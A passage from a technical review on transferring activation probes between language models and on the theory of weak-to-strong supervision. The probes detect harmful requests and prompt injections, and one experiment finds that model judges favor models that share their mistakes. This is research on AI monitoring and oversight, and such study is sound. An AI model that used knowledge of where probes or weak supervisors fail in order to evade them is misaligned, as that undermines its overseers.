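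The evidence from Sadeghi and Becker is more mixed. They fitted ridge maps and rotations on the same Wikipedia texts, and the two methods transferred probes about equally well in 10 of 12 cases. The two exceptions were sentiment probes moved into Gemma. Probes from Llama retained 86% of native performance with the ridge map and 57% with the rotation, while probes from Qwen retained 91% and 76%.

At the layer Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical Gemma activation had a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in Llama and 40 in Qwen. Most of Gemma's mean difference for sentiment also seems to lie along directions that carry little information about sentiment. A ridge map can give less weight to target directions that vary enormously, but a rotation cannot. This is a plausible reason for the two failures, though they didn't test it.

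The best map also depends on what it transfers, since Murphy and Brostow's word vectors steered slightly better after an unconstrained linear map than after a rotation.

### Probes that rely on weak directions

The probe itself can cause a related problem. To measure how well individual directions match, Alpman and Altun rotated the main directions of variation within each class from the source model into the target, then checked whether the same held-out inputs scored high on both versions. Correlations were about 0.2 to 0.3 higher for the quarter of directions with the most variance than for the quarter with the least.

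How much a probe relies on the weaker directions depends on γ, which sets how far the probe w(γ) corrects for covariance. Written out in full, the blended covariance is

Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and τ is its average variance per direction. Along a direction with variance e, the probe's weight is the difference between the class means divided by (1 − γ)e + γτ.

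Suppose τ is 1 and the class means differ equally along two directions, one with variance 10 and the other with variance 0.01. At γ = 0.001, the probe puts 909 times as much weight on the lower-variance direction. The ratio falls to 11 at γ = 0.5 and 2 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, where w is the mean difference, the weights are equal.

The next table gives the AUROC of transferred and native probes, in that order, for the 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models with 600 anchors.

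| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.940 / 0.965 | 0.964 / 0.974 | 0.973 / 0.980 | 0.978 / 0.980 |
| XSTest | 0.866 / 0.916 | 0.898 / 0.937 | 0.930 / 0.957 | 0.970 / 0.976 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 / 0.853 | 0.739 / 0.929 | 0.813 / 0.931 | 0.824 / 0.873 |
| Math difficulty | 0.608 / 0.736 | 0.614 / 0.750 | 0.669 / 0.778 | 0.776 / 0.787 |

Transfer improved with γ on every task. On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 made the transferred probe slightly better but the native probe clearly worse. On the other tasks, the mean difference was at least as good natively as any other setting, so part of its advantage in transfer is that it was a better probe to begin with. But retention also rose a lot, for instance from 48% to 95% on math.

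Choosing a probe's settings by its performance on the source model can therefore make it transfer poorly. Logistic probes tuned this way scored 0.054 lower than mean-difference probes over the four tasks (95% interval 0.035 to 0.069, accounting for shared models).

Some of that difference comes from changing datasets rather than models, since the probes tested on XSTest were trained on JailbreakBench. When Alpman and Altun trained and tested logistic probes on the same model, raising the number of training examples from 50 to 200 lowered their AUROC on XSTest from 0.979 to 0.958, while the mean-difference probe stayed at 0.980.

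The preference for mean differences has several exceptions:

- On prompt injections from an unfamiliar dataset, logistic probes scored about 0.055 higher after transfer than mean-difference probes, with either SQuAD or mixed anchors.
- In the 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo, transfer rose steadily with γ on only two of the four tasks, although γ = 1 was still best on all four.
- Halfway through the models, γ = 0.9 did very slightly better than γ = 1 on XSTest and TruthfulQA.
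- A logistic probe trained on the rotated activations of several source models at once reached 0.847 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.821 for the average of their mean-difference probes. It did worse on XSTest and math.

Sadeghi and Becker's results are a larger exception. Their truthfulness probes worked best near γ = 0.5 and also transferred well at that setting, while Alpman and Altun's TruthfulQA probes kept only about 56% of their native performance. Gemma 3 12B's weak mean-difference probes scored 0.52 to 0.58 when applied to Llama and Qwen.

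The number of anchors may explain part of the disagreement, since Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 and Alpman and Altun's sweep used 600. When Alpman and Altun went from 600 to 20,000 anchors, their logistic probes improved from 0.820 to 0.863, while mean differences gained much less. Correcting for covariance may therefore be less risky with many anchors.

### Separating noise from mismatch

A transferred probe and a native one may have a low cosine because the models represent the property differently, or because the researchers estimated one or both directions badly from a few hundred examples. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun split the labeled data in half and trained a probe on each half in each model.

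If two probes from the same model have a cosine of only 0.1, noise makes up most of each estimate. Two models could then agree perfectly and their probes would still have a cosine of about 0.1. The correction divides the observed cosine between models by the level that noise alone would allow:

corrected cosine = average of cos(Rw_A⁽¹⁾, w_B⁽²⁾) and cos(Rw_A⁽²⁾, w_B⁽¹⁾), divided by √( cos(w_A⁽¹⁾, w_A⁽²⁾) · cos(w_B⁽¹⁾, w_B⁽²⁾) )

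The numbers in parentheses show which half of the data each term uses. The numerator compares opposite halves, so quirks of shared examples can't make the models look more alike. A second division accounts for the part of the probe that 600 anchors can't transfer. A result of 1 would mean the models agree completely after correcting for noise and the limited number of anchors.

| Task | Same model, two halves (γ = 0.3 → 1) | Between models, corrected: 12 Qwen and Gemma pairs | Between models, corrected: 18 pairs with Llama or OLMo |
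|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.09 → 0.97 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.46 |
| XSTest | 0.16 → 0.97 | 0.47 → 0.51 | 0.27 → 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.18 → 0.95 | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.35 |
| Math difficulty | 0.08 → 0.78 | −0.01 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.23 |

At γ = 0.3 the estimates are so noisy that two probes from the same model hardly resemble each other. Much of the benefit of the mean difference is that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate it. But noise is only part of the explanation, because the corrected values are well below 1 even at γ = 1.

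TruthfulQA was the only dataset where using the mean difference also clearly and consistently reduced the remaining mismatch. On harmful requests, it shrank in one set of pairs and grew in the other. The math results come from only 54 examples per half, so they are rough.

Probes can also transfer well without a close overall match between models. On harmful requests, transferred probes kept 99% of native performance even though the corrected agreement was only about 0.5 to 0.6.

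### How a nearly perpendicular direction can work

Math difficulty is a more extreme case, with about 95% retention at a cosine of only 0.13, or an angle of about 83 degrees.

The AUROC formula explains how this is possible. If w has length 1, then w · Δμ is the length of Δμ times the cosine between the two, so

AUROC = Φ( cosine × ‖Δμ‖ / (√2 × spread along w) )

A low cosine brings the average scores of the classes closer together, but this does little harm if the scores within each class also become less spread out.

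Suppose the native probe points along Δμ, with a separation of 2 and a spread of 1. Its AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or 0.92. A transferred direction with a cosine of 0.13 to Δμ has a separation of 0.26. If its spread is 0.15, the ratio is 1.73 and the AUROC is Φ(1.73/√2) = Φ(1.23), or 0.89. The transferred probe then retains 0.39/0.42, or about 93%, of the native probe's AUROC above 0.5. With a spread of 1, the same direction would have an AUROC of 0.57.

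By the same formula, the real math probe's scores would need about one-seventh the spread of the native probe's. That is plausible, because activations vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. The native probe's direction also came from only 108 labeled problems. Chance differences between the class means are largest along the directions where activations vary most, so they can pull the probe toward those directions without helping it separate the classes.

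Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive nearly the same relationship for a probe moved between contexts within one model. In their example, the probe learns to tell squares from circles among red shapes and then classifies blue ones. With the threshold midway between the blue classes, its error rate is about

Φ( −cosine × ‖Δμ‖ / (2 × spread) )

where Δμ is the difference between the blue class means and the cosine compares the shape directions in the two colors. When they trained a network on synthetic data, the error fell as the cosine rose. Cosine is a good predictor there because separation and spread matter less to the changes. Between language models they can differ enough to outweigh it.

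Steering directions show something similar. Sadeghi and Becker moved two sentiment directions into Gemma. These had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference direction, but still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect.

### Agreement along the task's own directions

For a single probe, the relevant similarity is how far the transferred direction separates the two classes in the target model, relative to the spread within each class. A measure that averages over tasks, such as CKA, can easily miss this because it gives the most weight to high-variance directions, which also match best. Scores based on how well one model's activations predict the other's have the same weakness. In experiments by Cloos and colleagues, optimizing a linear-regression score recovered the lower-variance of two components only once the score was already high, unless their variances were similar.

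Measuring the relevant quantity directly requires labeled examples of the task. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.06 for an AUROC near 0.9, which is too wide to distinguish most of the maps in this section. Those 100 labels are also more than a replacement probe would need. With 64 labels, Alpman and Altun's best native probes matched or beat the transferred probe on all four main tasks, by 0.08 on TruthfulQA and by about 0.01 or less on the others.

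An operator with unlabeled text from the task could instead compare the source probe's scores with the transferred probe's scores on the same inputs. A high correlation would mean the two probes rank those inputs similarly. This check needs no labels, but it can't detect cases where the correct labels differ between models, as with sycophancy. A low correlation wouldn't prove failure, because the transferred probe could still separate the classes while ordering the inputs within each class differently.

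Even a label-free measure that takes the probe into account may not predict transfer. Alpman and Altun expected logistic probes to transfer better when a larger share of their weight lay in the anchors' leading directions. Across the four main tasks, the rank correlation between that share and retention was 0.01.

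## Predicting weak supervision from the two models' representations

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles and a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4 students trained only to imitate a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered about half the performance gap on the language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor, brought the students close to the level of GPT-3.5.

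In Burns and colleagues' explanation, a strong model has already learned the relevant distinctions during pre-training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which one the task is about. Labels with mistakes can do that as long as the mistakes don't match something else the strong model represents well.

One of their experiments fits this explanation. After the student trained on weak labels, new linear heads fitted to its activations with correct labels averaged 78% accuracy, up from 72% for heads fitted to its original activations. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, even though many of those labels were wrong.

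If the explanation is right, the outcome of weak-to-strong training should depend on what the student represents and what the supervisor's labels leave out. Xue and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem and then developed it into a score that can be computed without labels.

### What the supervisor can't express

The theory covers linear heads on fixed representations. The supervisor trains on one set of examples and the student on another, which has n examples. The theorem is about the difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's on new inputs:

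prediction gap = average of ( student's prediction − ceiling's prediction )²

If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction gap nearly equals the student's error. With light regularization and well-behaved representations, the student's error is approximately the prediction gap plus the ceiling's error. In general, the square root of the student's error is at most the square root of the prediction gap plus the square root of the ceiling's error.

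Xue and colleagues split each representation into a principal part, which lies in a subspace spanned by some eigenvectors of its covariance, and a remainder. They assume that five conditions hold with high probability for both models:

- The representations and labels have bounded size.
- In the principal subspace, each set of examples is representative. Its covariance, and its correlation with the labels, are close to their true values.
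- In the remainder, the table of dot products between examples in one set is close to a constant γ times the identity matrix, or else very small.
- Dot products in the remainder between examples from different sets are small.
- The remainder has little variance in any direction.

The last three conditions mean that a model may use the remainder to memorize its training labels, but what it memorizes hardly affects its predictions on new inputs. A representation with a few strong directions and a very large number of weak, noisy ones, for example, satisfies all five conditions.

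For the supervisor, let K_w be the table of dot products between the principal parts of the n examples, and let β_w be the strength of the penalty on large weights. Then

P_w = (K_w/n) (K_w/n + (β_w + γ_w)I)⁻¹

The matrix P_w takes a list of n labels and returns the part that the supervisor can reproduce. It multiplies the labels' component along a direction with variance λ by λ / (λ + β_w + γ_w). Harvey and colleagues used the same kind of matrix for ridge readouts, but P_w is restricted to the principal part. P_s is the corresponding matrix for the student.

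The theorem also requires each penalty to stay bounded and to be at least as large as δ, a number that sets how far the remainder's table may depart from the third condition. If y is the list of correct labels, then

prediction gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w) y/√n‖² ± a term that vanishes as n grows

The operators apply from right to left. I − P_w leaves the part of the labels that the supervisor can't reproduce, which is its error. P_s then keeps the part of this error that the student can express. The student learns this part along with everything else in the labels, and this learned error separates the student from the ceiling.

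### Which mistakes the student inherits

Suppose the student represents two uncorrelated features, e₁ and e₂, each with variance 1, and the supervisor represents only e₁. The correct labels are 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂, and there is no regularization. The supervisor reproduces 0.8e₁ and misses 0.6e₂. The student can express e₂, so P_s keeps all of the missing part, and the prediction gap is 0.6² = 0.36. The labels' total squared size is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so weak supervision loses 36% of it.

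In this case the student does no better than its supervisor. Both predict 0.8e₁ and have an error of 0.36, while the ceiling's error is 0. The student represents e₂, but the weak labels contain no information about it.

If the student also represented only e₁, the prediction gap would be 0 but the student's error would still be 0.36, because the ceiling would miss e₂ as well. A small prediction gap therefore doesn't guarantee a low student error. The gap is useful mainly for comparing different supervisors of the same student.

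A student improves on its supervisor when some of the supervisor's mistakes lie outside what the student represents. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the label y has variance 1 and the student represents it exactly. The supervisor's only useful feature is a mixture of y and unrelated noise ζ:

√0.6 y + √0.4 ζ

The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its total error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from underestimating y by 0.4y and 0.24 comes from the noise term, 0.49ζ. The student has no principal feature for ζ, so it doesn't reproduce the noise, and its error is only the 0.16 from the underestimate.

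In the same example, the student also has many weak coordinates of random noise, which it can use to fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training examples, including the ζ part. Its error on new inputs is still 0.16. This is called benign overfitting, and because of it, a student's agreement with its supervisor on the training examples is a poor guide to which mistakes it will repeat on new inputs.

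### Taking the labels out

The theorem can't be used directly as a forecast because it contains the correct labels y. Xue and colleagues remove them with an upper bound:

prediction gap ≤ C · ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² + a vanishing term

Here C is the average squared label, which is constant for a given dataset, and ‖·‖ is now the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The label-free metric is ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, and lower values predict better students. A second version from the paper, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives a tighter bound when the ceiling is good. The two performed similarly in experiments.

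Without the labels, the result becomes a worst-case bound. For the student with features e₁ and e₂, the metric and the bound are both 1, although the actual prediction gap is 0.36. The bound would be exact only if the labels lay entirely along e₂.

With exact projections, the metric would often be useless. If the student has more principal directions than the supervisor, the supervisor's principal directions always miss some combination of the student's entirely, and the metric is 1 however good the supervisor is. It can distinguish such supervisors only because regularization makes P_s shrink the student's weaker directions. The metric therefore depends heavily on the amount of shrinkage and on the cutoff for what counts as principal.

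Neither is known for a real model. Xue and colleagues keep the directions whose variance is at least α times the largest, and replace β + γ with a single adjustable number. This gives four values to set, two for the student and two shared by all the supervisors.

Swapping the two models changes this metric but not CKA. The metric does not penalize a supervisor for representing things the student lacks. It measures the worst gap in coverage, whereas CKA takes a weighted average.

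### Testing the metric on eight datasets

Xue and colleagues ran three experiments. Each used one student and many supervisors:

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties, such as solubility | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | linear head on frozen representations |
| Two sets of moral judgments | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | linear head on frozen representations |
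| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | the whole model |

The last two rows together cover the five language tasks and 52 language models mentioned in the paper's summary. In all three experiments, students generally had larger errors when the metric was higher, and the rank correlations were strong.

The first two experiments match the theory closely, although the second used a classification loss instead of squared error. The third goes well beyond the theory because the student's representations changed during training. There, Xue and colleagues computed the metric from activations throughout the original pre-trained models because final-layer activations had worked less well. The metric still predicted which supervisors would produce better students, which suggests that the original representations matter even when the whole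 model is trained.

The correlations in the third experiment are probably somewhat too high. For each dataset, the paper reports the best result from a grid of 98 combinations of settings. Choosing the best combination requires the students' true errors, so the tuned metric is no longer label-free. But tuning can't explain the whole result, because even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. In the second experiment, some settings did worse, though most still gave a clear positive correlation.

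The molecular experiment used the same settings for all three datasets, so tuning is less of a concern. But its 150 supervisors provide less evidence than 150 independent models would. They came in three sizes, each with between 1 and 50 passes through the pre-training data, and two models of the same size that differ by a single pass are probably almost the same.

Each of the three experiments has only one student, so they test whether one can use the metric to choose a supervisor for a given student, but not whether one can use it to choose among students for a given supervisor.

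### The missing comparison with accuracy

Xue and colleagues compared their metric with model size and representation dimension. In the molecular experiment, some of the smallest supervisors produced better students than some models twice as wide, probably because they had trained for longer. The metric reflected this difference. Among the smaller language models in the third experiment, the metric still predicted the student's error well, but neither the number of activations nor the number of principal dimensions did.

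They didn't compare the metric with the most obvious alternative predictor, the supervisor's own accuracy. In their theory, the supervisor's error is I − P_w applied to the labels, and the prediction gap is the part of that error the student can express. A more accurate supervisor therefore has less error to pass on. More pre-training probably improves both a supervisor's accuracy and its coverage of the student's representation, so much of the metric's success might come from its correlation with accuracy.

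Measuring a supervisor's accuracy requires correct labels, but each supervisor in these experiments learned its task from such labels, and researchers could have held back a few hundred to test it. The metric has a real advantage only when the supervisor's knowledge comes from something other than correct labels, such as when a person judges work too difficult to check.

The metric should add something to accuracy in principle. If P_w and P_s are exact projections, the theorem implies that

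prediction gap ≤ ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² × supervisor's error

up to the vanishing term. The supervisor's error measures how much is missing from its labels, and the metric limits how much of that can reach the student. A regression with both as predictors would show whether the metric adds anything in practice.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example in which the supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict the student's error. The supervisors in two situations have the same average squared error of 5, spread over directions in the same proportions, but the student's error is 3 in one situation and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisor's largest error lies in a direction the student can represent.

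### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had earlier found a simpler relationship that doesn't involve the supervisor's representation at all. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Their main theorem states that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

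The student's gain over its supervisor is therefore at least as large as its error in imitating the supervisor. This matches an earlier observation by Burns and colleagues that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors.

The proof treats each prediction function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two of them is also available. All linear heads on a fixed representation form such a set. Training moves the student to the point in the set closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then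 at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

For unrestricted linear heads, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the inequality becomes an equality. In the example with noise ζ, the supervisor's error is 0.40, the misfit is 0.24 and the student's error is 0.16. In the example with e₁ and e₂, the student copies the supervisor exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both 0.

The theorem assumes squared error, unlimited weakly labeled data and a student able to represent the true function exactly. A second version relaxes the last two assumptions and adds error terms that shrink as the student's best possible function gets closer to the true one and as the number of examples n grows. The terms that depend on n shrink only as n^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many examples. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely tracked the misfit.

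Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels, but only after the student has trained, so using it to choose a supervisor takes more compute than using a score computed beforehand. They also have to measure it on new inputs, because a student that overfits benignly has almost no misfit on its training examples, even if it performs much better than its supervisor.

The supervisor with the largest misfit also may not produce the best student. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.50 and a misfit of 0.20, and another has an error of 0.25 and no misfit. The first supervisor's student gains more over its supervisor but still has the higher error, 0.30 against 0.25. Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between error and misfit, but measuring each supervisor's error again requires labels.

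Misfit and Xue and colleagues' metric measure different parts of the supervisor's error. The two theories therefore don't conflict, although misfit seems to favor supervisors that disagree with the student and the metric seems to favor those that cover what the student represents. With linear heads and a student that can represent the truth, the error splits into a part that the student can express, which it inherits, and a part that it can't, which becomes the misfit. The metric bounds the first part. A supervisor with good coverage can still have a large misfit if its remaining mistakes come from features that the student lacks.

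### What unlabeled data can't reveal

Li and Cai work out exactly what is missing when there are no correct labels. Let f be the truth, g the supervisor's predictions and s the predictions of the student trained on them. If ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of two sets of predictions and ‖a‖² is ⟨a, a⟩, then

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

Every term except the last can be computed without labels. The last term involves the part of the supervisor's predictions that the student didn't reproduce. For a linear head without regularization, this term is 0 if the student can represent the truth, and the gain then equals the misfit. Otherwise, the sign of the gain can't be determined from unlabeled data.

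In one of the paper's examples, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The student represents u and z but not v. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the truth is ½u + v, the student does worse than the supervisor, with an error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the student does better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The unlabeled data are identical in both cases. The supervisor does much worse than always predicting 0, which would give an error of 1.25 in either case, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

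Choosing between two supervisors requires a different unknown. The difference between the errors of their students is

‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩

This remains unknown even if the student can represent the truth. A researcher might therefore know how much each supervisor's student improves without knowing which student is best.

These results also explain why Xue and colleagues could only give a bound. If a supervisor learned by least squares on its own features, its predictions show the part of the truth that those features can express. The prediction gap depends entirely on the rest, and unlabeled data contain no information about that part. A label-free score can therefore predict the gap only if real tasks tend to follow some regular pattern, such as having similar amounts of signal in the directions that different supervisors miss.

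Comparing m supervisors requires at most m − 1 additional averages like ⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩, however wide the student's representation is, and a modest set of correct labels is enough to estimate them. An operator who can get even a few reliable labels may do better by using them to compare candidate students than by relying on similarity alone. These results cover only linear training on fixed representations, not full fine-tuning.

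### Pre-training makes the student correctable

All of these theories start with a student that already has a good representation. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study where that representation comes from and what happens without it.

In their model, an input x has d coordinates, and the correct label is a nonlinear function of v*·x, where v* is a unit vector. The supervisor uses a different direction that has a fixed positive overlap with v*. The student starts from its own direction w and adjusts it by gradient descent on the supervisor's labels. Inputs vary most along one direction, which pre-training finds without labels. Pre-training helps if that direction is close enough to v*.

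A student that starts from a random direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with v*, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. For the difficult functions in the paper, which have no overall linear or quadratic trend, this overlap is too small for the student to learn from when the number of examples is proportional to d. The student stays near its starting point even if it trains on correct labels, so it ends up worse than its supervisor.

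A pre-trained student can start close enough to v* for training to work. Within a certain region around v*, the gradient G of the loss on weak labels satisfies

G · (w − v*) ≥ μr² − φr

where r is the distance between w and v*, μ measures the pull toward the truth, and φ limits the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. The right-hand side is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ, so training moves the student toward the truth until it gets about that close. Beyond that point, the supervisor's bias can cancel any further progress. The guaranteed region is tiny, with a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three functions they calculated, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

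Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of pre-training checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pre-training. This ability correlated with how well the checkpoint represented concepts as linear directions, which fits Burns and colleagues' explanation. But many abilities improve during pre-training, so this correlation alone isn't enough to conclude that linear representations cause the effect.

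The checkpoint results suggest that the quality of the student's representation matters for forecasting, separately from its similarity to the supervisor's. Two early checkpoints could get a high similarity score, as untrained networks do, even if the student has not learned enough to surpass its supervisor.

### Reward models under a change of preferences

Burns and colleagues' weakest results were for reward models, which score chatbot answers by how much people would like them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether student reward models still do well on preference data from a different source. It used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each supervisor and student learned from one dataset and was then tested on that dataset and the other two of the same kind. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with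 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion.

Students trained in the ordinary way beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on a different dataset, tied in one, and were 0.04 percentage points behind in the other. These results are more favorable than the title, which suggests that the gains disappear. The next table averages the results over all the datasets and both model pairs, in percentage points of accuracy. The second row is for students trained with a penalty, described below.

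| Student training | Gain over supervisor, same dataset | Gain, different dataset | Gap to ceiling, same dataset | Gap, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 1.20 | 2.43 | 1.01 | 6.37 |
| With penalty on changed activations | 2.27 | 3.44 | −0.11 | 5.45 |

The average gain over the supervisor was larger on different datasets, but the gap to the ceiling got much worse. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of the 6.37-point gap to the weak labels. The other 5.22 would have remained even if the student had trained on correct labels from the original dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and annotators' preferences, so a student can learn one dataset's preferences correctly and still be wrong about another's.

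The share of the performance gap recovered is misleading here because the supervisor was sometimes almost as good as the ceiling. In one Qwen test, the supervisor and the ceiling were less than 0.1 percentage points apart, and a student trained with Burns and colleagues' confidence term recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. The same student was 0.39 points worse than its supervisor on another dataset.

The penalty in the second row discourages the student's final-layer activations from moving away from their pre-trained values. For each answer token, it adds a small multiple of the squared distance between the student's activation and the original model's. Students trained this way beat their supervisors in 23 of the 24 tests on different datasets, and their average gain rose by about one point. The exception was a Qwen student that scored 2.61 points below its supervisor.

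In a comparison on one dataset with the Llama models, Le and colleagues also tried limiting change by stopping training early, training fewer parameters or penalizing changes to the weights. Each method did better than ordinary training on both of the other datasets, although none gave as good an overall balance as the penalty on activations. This fits the idea that useful representations from pre-training are worth preserving, but the study doesn't establish that changes in representation cause the failures.

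The gains also varied widely for the same pair of models. The Llama student that learned from UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, beat its supervisor by 5.79 points on HelpSteer3 but by 0.60 on Anthropic Helpful, two other helpfulness datasets. Xue and colleagues' metric depends on the inputs, so researchers could compute it separately on unlabeled text from each dataset. But the metric relies on the assumption that the student is trained and tested on the same kind of data, and neither paper examines whether it still works when the training and test data differ.

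## When likeness between supervisor and student helps and when it hurts

Xue and colleagues' metric favors a supervisor whose representations cover what the student's representations contain. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that students improved more when their supervisors were less like them. The two results are compatible, despite seeming opposed, because they concern different kinds of likeness and different measures of success.

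### Overlap in mistakes

Goel and colleagues compare models' answers to multiple-choice questions, not their activations. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own predicted probabilities, averaged over all questions. For chance agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has m options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, then

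chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models answer two-option questions with full confidence, and each is right 80% of the time. Independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the questions. If these two agree on 84%, CAPA is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

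CAPA requires labels, because p₁ and p₂ depend on the correct answers. It is also only indirect evidence about representations, because models that give similar answers can still represent inputs differently.

### More improvement from supervisors that answer differently

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained every pair on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, for a total of 180 runs. For each run, they computed CAPA between the supervisor after it had learned the task and the student before its training.

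| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

CAPA had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's improvement. Much of this reflects accuracy, because a student that starts out guessing has a CAPA near 0 with any supervisor and also has the most to learn. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. CAPA accounts for 72% of the variation in improvement on its own, but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The remaining correlation was statistically significant, although the 180 runs share just seven models and 15 tasks.

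The result also comes mainly from comparing tasks. A given student improved more on tasks where its answers differed more from its supervisor's, but this doesn't establish that a more different supervisor would have been better for any one task. For a given student and task, the starting accuracy and the strong ceiling are fixed, so a supervisor that produces more improvement must leave a smaller shortfall from the ceiling. Across tasks, however, both can be large if the student starts far below its ceiling. On average, the improvement was 7.4 percentage points and the shortfall was 3.8. Testing whether CAPA helps in choosing a supervisor would require comparing the four supervisors of one student on one task.

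### Elicitation and complementary knowledge

Burns and colleagues explained weak-to-strong gains as elicitation, in which weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues proposed that the student also gains knowledge that only the supervisor had, which they call complementary knowledge. To separate the two effects, they sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a student trained on correct labels was right.

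On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on weak labels answered 71.9% correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, since the supervisor's own answers were wrong. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, students trained on weak labels still answered 42.2% correctly, which they attribute to complementary knowledge.

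The second inference is weaker. Training the same model twice produces somewhat different mistakes, especially on hard questions with only two possible answers. A second student trained on correct labels would therefore get a share of the first one's mistakes right without any supervisor. Only the amount by which the 42.2% exceeds that share is evidence of complementary knowledge.

Goel and colleagues estimate that a student could reach 89.2% if it combined all of the supervisor's knowledge with everything that correct labels can elicit. This estimate is optimistic, because the student would have to pick the right source on each question.

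Likeness can also distort supervision when the supervisor grades answers instead of writing them. In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the judged model. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

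### Which errors a student inherits

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, give a mathematical reason why differences can help. Their supervisor learns from n labels that contain random noise of variance σ². If its representation has d_w dimensions, the noise adds this much to its average squared error:

supervisor's noise error = σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

The student has d_s dimensions and trains on N weak labels. Let d_shared be the overlap between the two sets of dimensions, which can be fractional if they line up only partly. Then

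student's noise error = σ² [ d_shared + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_shared) ] / (n − d_w − 1)

In the shared dimensions, the student copies the supervisor's error in full, and more weak labels don't reduce it. Errors along dimensions that only the supervisor has act as random label noise for the student, so they average out as the number of weak labels, N, grows. If d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and N is 2,000, the student inherits about 10% of the supervisor's noise error when the two models share 10 dimensions and about 48% when they share 90.

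Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of recognizing a car's brand. A supervisor might identify the brand by the car's shape and a student by its logo. If noisy labels have led the supervisor to associate some shapes with the wrong brands, its mistakes have little to do with logos, and a student trained on enough cars can avoid learning them.

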